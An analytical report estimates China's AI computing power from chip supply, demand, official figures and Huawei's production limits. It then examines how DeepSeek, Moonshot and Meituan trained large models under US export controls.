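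The individual rental deals on record are much smaller than ChinaTalk's estimate for all rentals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion contract that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese provider. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, less than 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

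*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most Chinese companies could be renting after American laboratories have taken their share. According to the analysis, the lower figure is more likely if press reports are accurate. The lower figure is well below ChinaTalk's central estimate but within ChinaTalk's range.

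Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs, since Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are feasible, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong, since the links between the chips have to be fast, but the link to a developer in Beijing does not. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out.

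Rented compute is also easier to lose than owned compute. The count predates the November 2026 rule on remote access, which could affect more than a third of the total if BIS refuses licences.

### Working back from demand

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to infer the number of chips from the work they do. Its author and the author of the supply count did not share results until both had finished. The calculation goes as follows:

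1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other inference keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running all the time.
2. Chips in service process requests only about 55% of the time, so this work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100-equivalents.
3. Training takes 298 million H100-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 more.
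4. Together these make a minimum of about 558,000. If only 20% of the chips China has ever bought are working at a given moment, the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million.

The result matches the supply count almost exactly, but it depends heavily on the 20% in the last step. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or for the next training run. The compute in use at an average moment is 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training. Dividing the total by 20% gives only 1.4 million. Taken literally, the published calculation means that four fifths of China's chips are in transit, in reserve or not yet installed, which is hard to reconcile with the compute shortages that Chinese developers describe. The agreement between the two estimates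 is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users of chatbots and similar features need only about 1,000 H100s, while business customers need about 50,000, the largest share of inference demand. A large population of occasional users therefore adds little to China's need for chips, but wider use of AI at work could add a lot.

### The official figures

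China's National Data Administration put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second, at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. The announcement does not state the precision of those operations. If they are 16-bit, the total equals 1.6 million H100s, each performing 989 trillion operations a second. If they are 8-bit, which an H100 performs twice as fast, it equals 0.8 million.

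ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million chips inside China, excluding rentals. The government's figure comes close to this if it is read as 16-bit computing power. It is a better check than the demand-side estimate because the government has its own sources. However, the government's figure may include chips that are installed but hardly used, and there is no way to tell whether it includes smuggled ones.

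China's intelligent computing capacity was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports an official figure of 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September, up 146% in a year. At 16-bit precision, the increase since December equals the computing power of about 1 million H100s, which is plausible for nine months of Chinese chip production and some imports.

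The industry ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That is less than four times the September figure and would require growth of only about 37% a year. Either the ministry expects growth to slow sharply or it has chosen a target it can easily beat.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Yearly production indicates how the stock will change. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026. Huawei's 2026 chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

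Epoch AI calculated its estimate from the memory available for each chip. The compute figures below, calculated from the chips' rated speeds, add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
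| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half the chips have no HBM, and only about a seventh of the compute comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Each new 950 chip provides less compute than an older 910C. Huawei shrank the logic dies in the 950, probably because SMIC makes fewer defective chips when the dies are small.

Other estimates of yearly output are similar. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still put its computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expected Chinese production to be 1–2% of American production in 2026.

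### Why memory is the main limit

Memory now limits Huawei's AI chip production more than logic dies do. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research company SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies. With enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but Chinese HBM would suffice for only 250,000 to 300,000.

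Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's later estimate is higher, largely because of Huawei's 950PR chip, which uses memory that China can make in quantity. SemiAnalysis considered such memory unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference that depends least on memory speed, so the chip avoids part of this problem, but it cannot replace chips that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

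News from November 2026 suggests that memory is still very scarce. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes HBM in volume and that Huawei has not named the source of its HBM. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high.

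Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease and the weakness of each chip to matter more. It compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

| | Usable HBM | Compute per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 | 2.7 | about 200 |
| 2028 | 11 | 9 | about 100 |

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is converting production lines to HBM. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Nvidia's new chips will perform far more arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory. Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would grow to around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, still only about 1% of Nvidia's.

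Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. For work such as producing long answers, the gap is therefore several times narrower than the arithmetic figures suggest, though still very wide. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI calls implausible, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

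### Taiwanese dies and Korean memory

Huawei's earlier output overstates what China can make by itself, because some of it relied on wafers from Taiwan's TSMC. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of these wafers through another Chinese firm, Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite an estimate that Huawei got more than 2 million logic dies this way, while Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it complied with the rules.

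An Ascend 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two, so the 1.25 million Ascends in ChinaTalk's count contain about 1.9 million dies. TSMC's deliveries could have covered all of them, although SMIC made some. The count describes the chips as "made by Chinese companies", but "designed in China" would be more accurate because much of the silicon came from Taiwan.

China obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, according to Patel and colleagues. The South Korean company Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between when the United States announced its controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

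These purchases suggest that gaps in the controls and advance notice of them let China keep producing chips for about two years. They also suggest that Huawei's growth through 2026 is weak evidence of how fast it can grow afterwards. SemiAnalysis concludes that Washington should tighten the controls on memory and chipmaking tools.

### Larger packages, bigger clusters and stacked logic

Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come mostly from putting more silicon into each package. Packages with more parts are more likely to fail, and each failure wastes more silicon. If the plan works, the 970 will come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

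Huawei has since moved some dates forward. At a company event in September 2026, it announced that the training version of the Ascend 960 would arrive three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei also admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand, and an earlier launch does not give it more memory.

Connecting chips into bigger clusters raises the share of their speed that a developer can use, but does not add to the number of chips. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. On rated speed, a full SuperPoD would perform about 17 times as many 4-bit operations per second as a rack of 72 B300s. But Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed at once, while data between distant chips in the SuperPoD has to pass through shared links that may be congested.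 Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, and some model designs suit this arrangement, but Huawei has not published measurements that show how well it works.

The most ambitious plan is to stack logic dies, which Huawei calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area without better lithography. Huawei reports a 54% gain in density for a 2026 phone chip that uses the technique, but it does not plan an Ascend chip with stacked logic until 2030.

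Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small and stay cool. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work with the same density of defects. If a manufacturer stacked untested dies in pairs, about half the phone stacks would have two good dies, but fewer than 2% of the AI stacks would. Testing dies before stacking them avoids part of this loss but does not increase the number of good dies. Nvidia reportedly plans stacked logic for 2028 on a far more advanced process.

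In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China begins processing 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026 and that Huawei's chips keep doubling in speed with each generation. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is up to 20 times its 2026 output, but only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### Horinger and the supply of electricity

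Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images of the cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of the chips. In November 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and its computers used 170 megawatts. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. It estimates that Horinger now has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

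Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the original Colossus needed about 1.5 kilowatts per Nvidia chip in early 2025. The difference is larger with newer Nvidia hardware. According to the specifications that Blablová and Rahman list, a B200 performs about twice as many 16-bit operations per unit of energy as an Ascend 910C.

China has enough electricity to tolerate this inefficiency. It generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as the United States. If China used hardware like Horinger's to match all the compute that Nvidia will ship in 2026, the computers would draw about 48 gigawatts, or 420 terawatt-hours over a year. That is around 4% of China's electricity, not counting what the data centres would need for cooling.

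But China would also need about 39 million Ascend chips, and Huawei will make 1.5 million. Cheap and plentiful power can make up for chips that waste energy, but not for a shortage of chips. Such power would be a larger advantage if China had many more chips, or if American companies could not get enough power for theirs.

Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, overlooked this when he asked why China could not use four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes the remark and disputes it. Huang is right that developers can spread AI work over many processors, but Nvidia had a commercial reason to argue that the controls were pointless.

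### Reconciling the ratios

Published comparisons of China's computing power range from an eighth of the world's compute to less than a hundredth of Nvidia's output. They measure different things and are mostly consistent with each other. All amounts below are in H100-equivalents.

| What is compared | China | Comparison | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock China can use, including rented chips | 2.8 million | World: 20 million | 14% |
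| Stock inside China | 1.8 million | World: 20 million | 9% |
| Stock inside each country | 1.8 million | United States: 14.4 million | 13% |
| Output in 2026 | Huawei: 880,000 | Nvidia: 23 million | 4% |
| Output in 2026 with Chinese HBM only | Huawei: 120,000 | Nvidia: 23 million | 0.5% |
| One large site | Horinger: 81,000 | Colossus 2: 1.2 million | 7% |

ChinaTalk describes China's share as about an eighth, though 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh. Without rented chips, the share drops to 9%, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 10%. The American figure in the table, 72% of the world total, comes from Epoch AI.

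On these central estimates, the United States has about eight times as much compute within its borders as China has within its own. Using ChinaTalk's ranges for the chips inside China, the ratio could be from 5:1 to 13:1. The round figure of 10:1 is therefore reasonable for chips installed in each country, though somewhat above the central estimate. Counting rented chips as China's lowers the ratio to about 5:1.

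The best measure of China's computing power depends on the question. The chips China owns and rents together are the best guide to how much AI labour it has now, provided the rentals continue, because it can run AI workers on both. For a single training run, the largest clusters and the budgets of individual developers matter more. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

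Nvidia's production in 2026 exceeds the world's stock at the time of ChinaTalk's count. If one year of output from Nvidia and Huawei were added to that stock, with all of Huawei's chips staying in China and none of Nvidia's going there, the share inside China would fall from 9% to about 6%. Other chipmakers and smuggling would change this result somewhat.

Large imports could change it much more. Each H200 provides almost as much compute as two Ascend 950s, so 300,000 of them would add about a third as much compute as Huawei's 2026 production. In August 2026, however, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described H200 deliveries as highly uncertain and forecast that domestic chips would take nearly 90% of China's high-end market that year.

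## Case studies: Chinese models built with limited hardware

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. On standard tests V3 did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. DeepSeek estimated that training it cost less than $6 million. The H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, was slower than the H100 only in its links to other chips, yet V3 became the usual example of efficient methods making up for poor hardware.

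### How V3 saved hardware

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the methods in detail. The most important ones reduce the need for arithmetic, memory and communication between chips.

Mixture of experts reduces arithmetic. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small networks, known as experts, and a router that chooses eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. All 671 billion still have to fit in memory, so the design needs less arithmetic but more memory and communication. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek corrects this after each training step by slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones.

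V3 compresses its attention memory, the record of the conversation that a model rereads for each new token. This record normally holds two long lists of numbers for every earlier token at every layer. V3 replaces each pair with one much shorter list that contains nearly the same information. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrinks the record by up to 93.3%. The smaller record takes up less space and bandwidth, so a chip can serve more users at once or handle longer conversations.

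Eight-bit numbers take up half as much memory as the 16-bit numbers developers had usually used to train large models, and the H800 can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But they cover such a narrow range that one unusually large value can ruin the precision of the others, so DeepSeek gives each small block of values its own scale. The H800 also loses precision when it adds long series of 8-bit products, and in one test the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

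DeepSeek reduced the delays caused by slow links by having chips communicate and compute at the same time. V3's experts are spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so at every layer tokens must be sent to the chips that hold the right experts and the results sent back. This took about as long as the computation itself, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that processes two batches together, so that a chip computes on one while the other's data is in transit. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links between servers were only a third as fast as those inside them.

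Only the work on communication addresses a weakness specific to the H800. The other techniques save money on any chip, so DeepSeek had good reason to develop them with or without export controls.

### What V3 cost

A standard formula gives the approximate compute for training:

FLOP = 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, an active parameter takes about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the developer's software works out how to change it. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

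6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is less than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, a level GPT-4 had passed in 2023. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, or about 54 days on its cluster. Each chip therefore averaged roughly 340 trillion useful operations a second, about 17% of its 8-bit peak.

Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster.

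DeepSeek's whole budget was certainly much larger than the cost of V3's final run. If the company had the 50,000 chips in the unconfirmed reports that Amodei mentions, a year's use of them at $2 per chip-hour would be worth about $880 million, more than 150 times as much. The smaller figure is roughly what it would cost to repeat V3's training once the method is known, while the larger is closer to the cost of running a laboratory that can develop the method.

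DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3, on 20 January 2025. Its training relied heavily on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's version of the method compares several answers to the same question, so it does not need a second large model to judge them. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes R1 as close to the frontier models of its time.

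### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. Training compute therefore grew roughly 2.2-fold a year, well below the long-run trend of 4.3-fold. A chip shortage would explain the slower growth, but so would a decision to spend more compute on experiments or on serving customers.

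The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a quarter less than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model beat the base model of V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, on most benchmarks. This is good evidence of gains in efficiency, although the company chose the tests.

V4's main design change reduces the computation and memory needed for long inputs. Some layers merge the records of neighbouring tokens and read only the most relevant results, while others merge many more tokens and read all the results. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for the records. DeepSeek also stores the experts' parameters in 4 bits instead of 8. These savings suit Huawei's chips because memory is the main limit on their production.

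V4 also depends less on the speed of the links between chips, one of the two measures used in the 2022 export rule. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, so that a chip can compute with one group while it exchanges data for the next. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed can support 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that extra speed beyond that brings little benefit. In its tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the method made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in general use.

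The evidence about V4's training hardware comes largely from unnamed sources. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes a senior US official as saying in February that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew. According to Tech Buzz China, Reuters also reported after V4's release that some of the training was done on Ascend chips. Both reports could be true, because different stages of training can use different chips. An earlier Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, said DeepSeek was training in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the bans.

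Adapting the model to Chinese chips seems to have been slow. TrendForce cites a report that V4 was months late because DeepSeek was rewriting parts of it to run on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker.

DeepSeek judged V4-Pro slightly weaker in reasoning than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It charged $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). In July DeepSeek updated V4-Flash without changing its architecture or size. The company said that additional post-training (training after the initial pass through trillions of tokens) raised the model's scores well above those of the V4-Pro preview on several coding and agent tests.

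### Moonshot's Kimi K3

In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that K3 still trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. K3 led both American models on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, but Fable 5 fell back to an older model on 35% of those tasks, which may have lowered its score.

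K3 takes the mixture-of-experts design further than V3, using 16 of its 896 experts for each token. In most of its layers, a fixed-size summary replaces the growing record of the conversation. Moonshot estimates that these and other changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2, its model from a year earlier.

Extra compute probably contributed more. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, and Tech Buzz China assumes that it was trained on 35 trillion tokens, the same number as a model from the Chinese company Meituan. The formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for K3 (Tech Buzz China reports 2.4 × 10²⁵). K2 had 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By these estimates, Moonshot used about seven times as much compute for K3 as for K2.

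The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from the cloud service of Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and would not say which chips it had supplied.

More seriously, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of buying servers with GB300 chips, part of the banned Blackwell line, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. Renting chips in Thailand could have been legal at the time, but buying the servers would not have been. OODA Loop, a news digest, reports that three people familiar with the matter also said Moonshot used Blackwells, among other chips, for K3.

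Moonshot may not have needed Blackwells for the final training run. If 20,000 H200s each did as much useful work per second as each H800 did in training V3, they could complete 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 37 days. Blackwells would have been valuable for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described an agreement to rent 32 servers, which Moonshot disputes. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be only 256 chips.

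K3 is therefore a poor example of a model built with limited hardware. If the reports are right, Moonshot used about ten times as many chips as DeepSeek had for V3, all of them American and some the best available. K3 is better evidence that chips got past the controls, or that rentals left a large gap in them. Later that month, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia after the United States announced its rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

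Downloading K3 is free, but running it takes a lot of hardware. At 4 bits each, its parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 18 H100s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected chips.

### Training on Chinese chips alone

Chinese developers have found Chinese chips much harder to use for training than for inference. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

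Meituan, a food-delivery and services company, said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on a cluster of more than 50,000 domestic chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this would have been "inconceivable" when the United States imposed its controls in October 2022.

Tech Buzz China tested the claim and concluded that it is feasible and consistent. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters at a time and trained on 35 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as V4-Pro. Tech Buzz China estimates that the run needed 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on the whole cluster, which it says fits Meituan's model report. However, Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took, how often chips failed or how much of the chips' speed it used.

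Meituan has also not named the chip. It said the chips had less memory than an H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. Tech Buzz China infers that the chip was something like Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes of memory. In *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, xyzlabs reports that many observers think it was the newer 910C, but says neither company has confirmed this. Either way, some of the logic dies may have come from Taiwan.

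Tech Buzz China estimates that each chip averaged about 70 trillion useful operations a second, a fifth of what an H800 averaged for V3. Meituan compensated by using about 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek. It also designed the model around its hardware. A block of 135 billion parameters stores common token patterns, which the model can look up instead of calculating.

Meituan's case is weaker on quality. The company compares LongCat-2.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. LongCat-2.0 scored above Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, as The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports. But Tech Buzz China finds that outside tests place it closer to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much lighter model.

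The four models compare as follows. The compute figures cover only the main training run.

| Model | Active and total parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s (disclosed) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion of 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Blackwells (US official); some use of Ascends (press) |
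| LongCat-2.0 | 48 billion of 1.6 trillion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Over 50,000 domestic chips (company's claim) |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion of 2.8 trillion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 Nvidia chips, some Blackwells (press) |

Other teams have moved later stages of training to Chinese chips. A group that included Huawei post-trained DeepSeek's V4 models on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware. The full title of the group's paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), indicates that this changed all the models' parameters. Still, adjusting a finished model takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

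Tech Buzz China thinks Chinese chips could support a model as large as K3. It estimates that the final training run would take about 49 days (range 33 to 146) on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, and could in theory take five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. Since the final run may use a fifth or less of a project's total compute, a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. That is a sixth to a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

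### Running models on Chinese chips

Inference on Chinese chips has gone more smoothly. When DeepSeek released V4, Huawei said its whole line of Ascend supernodes could run the model, according to the South China Morning Post. But DeepSeek warned that it could serve only a limited number of requests until Ascend 950s arrived in the second half of the year.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which did the work of about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. The figures come from a leaked transcript of the question session that later spread online.

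Tech Buzz China finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, but estimates that a GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends in training. It calculates that 16,000 Ascends running mostly V4-Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, more than the 3 to 10 trillion it thinks DeepSeek's paying customers use. Large-scale inference on Ascends was only a rumour until December, when DeepSeek said publicly that Ascend 950s already handled substantial traffic for its newer V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported.

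The fleet is small by American standards. Each Ascend 950 is equivalent to about half an H100, so 16,000 of them equal about 8,000 H100s, a sixtieth of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's inference compute in October 2025. DeepSeek also has other chips, but efficient models let it serve many people with little hardware.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese developers regularly complain about chips. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, warned that the gap with American models might be widening. Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the same event that OpenAI devoted enormous compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba's team used most of its compute just to meet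 customers' demands.

These speakers have reasons to stress the shortage. It gives them an excuse for weaker models and helps them ask investors for money or the government for support. Liang's leaked remarks were part of a pitch to investors, who would want to hear both that DeepSeek could manage with Huawei's chips and that more money would buy more of them. Tang, however, spoke days after Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong, when optimism would have served the company better.

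According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked compute. It also charged $15 for a million tokens of output, more than four times DeepSeek's price for V4-Pro. Turning customers away is more convincing evidence of a shortage than complaining about one, because a company with spare chips would have little reason to do it. But OpenAI and Anthropic also raised prices and limited use in 2026, so a shortage of compute is not by itself a sign that export controls are working.

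### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, a developer sends many questions to the teacher, collects its answers and trains the student to imitate them. The student can learn a good way of solving a problem without repeating the teacher's expensive trial and error.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is a normal technique. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the reasoning of a model from its own R1 series. For V4, it trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined them into a single student model, which wrote answers and learned from the probabilities the specialists assigned to each token. Outsiders usually see only a teacher's text, not these probabilities, which makes copying another company's model less efficient.

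American companies object to distillation without permission. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* recounts that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba of copying Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba's Qwen team used 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic benefits if people attribute its Chinese rivals' progress to copying. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and had switched between ways of accessing it to avoid detection, but he gave no evidence. He also distinguished covert copying from legitimate distillation.

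Chinese companies have said fairly little in reply. Moonshot did not answer The Next Web's request for comment on Kratsios's accusations. In the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in 2025, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, though web pages in its training data contained some. A blogger quoted by Morningstar argued that distillation could not produce a model as good as K3.

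If the accusations are true, the formula for training compute understates the resources used to create these models, because an American company paid for part of the work. Distillation also depends on having a good teacher model, so it helps a developer catch up more than take the lead. Both points make K3 weaker evidence of efficiency.

They do not make it worthless. Distillation mostly replaces work in post-training, and Moonshot still had to complete a very large training run beforehand. Nobody outside the company can say how much worse K3 would be without Claude's outputs, but Moonshot could find out by training the same base model with and without them.

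### What a case can establish

V3 proved that about 2,000 H800s were enough to train a model close to the best American models of 2024, and LongCat-2.0 is good evidence that a company can train a model of more than a trillion parameters without Nvidia chips. But companies rarely announce failed training runs, so the published cases make training with limited hardware look easier than it is.

A case study also cannot show what the company would have built with more chips. If DeepSeek's training compute had grown after V3 at the long-run rate of 4.3-fold a year, V4-Pro would have used about seven times as much as V3 instead of three times as much. The extra compute might have produced a better model or an earlier release, or DeepSeek might have used the chips to serve more customers.

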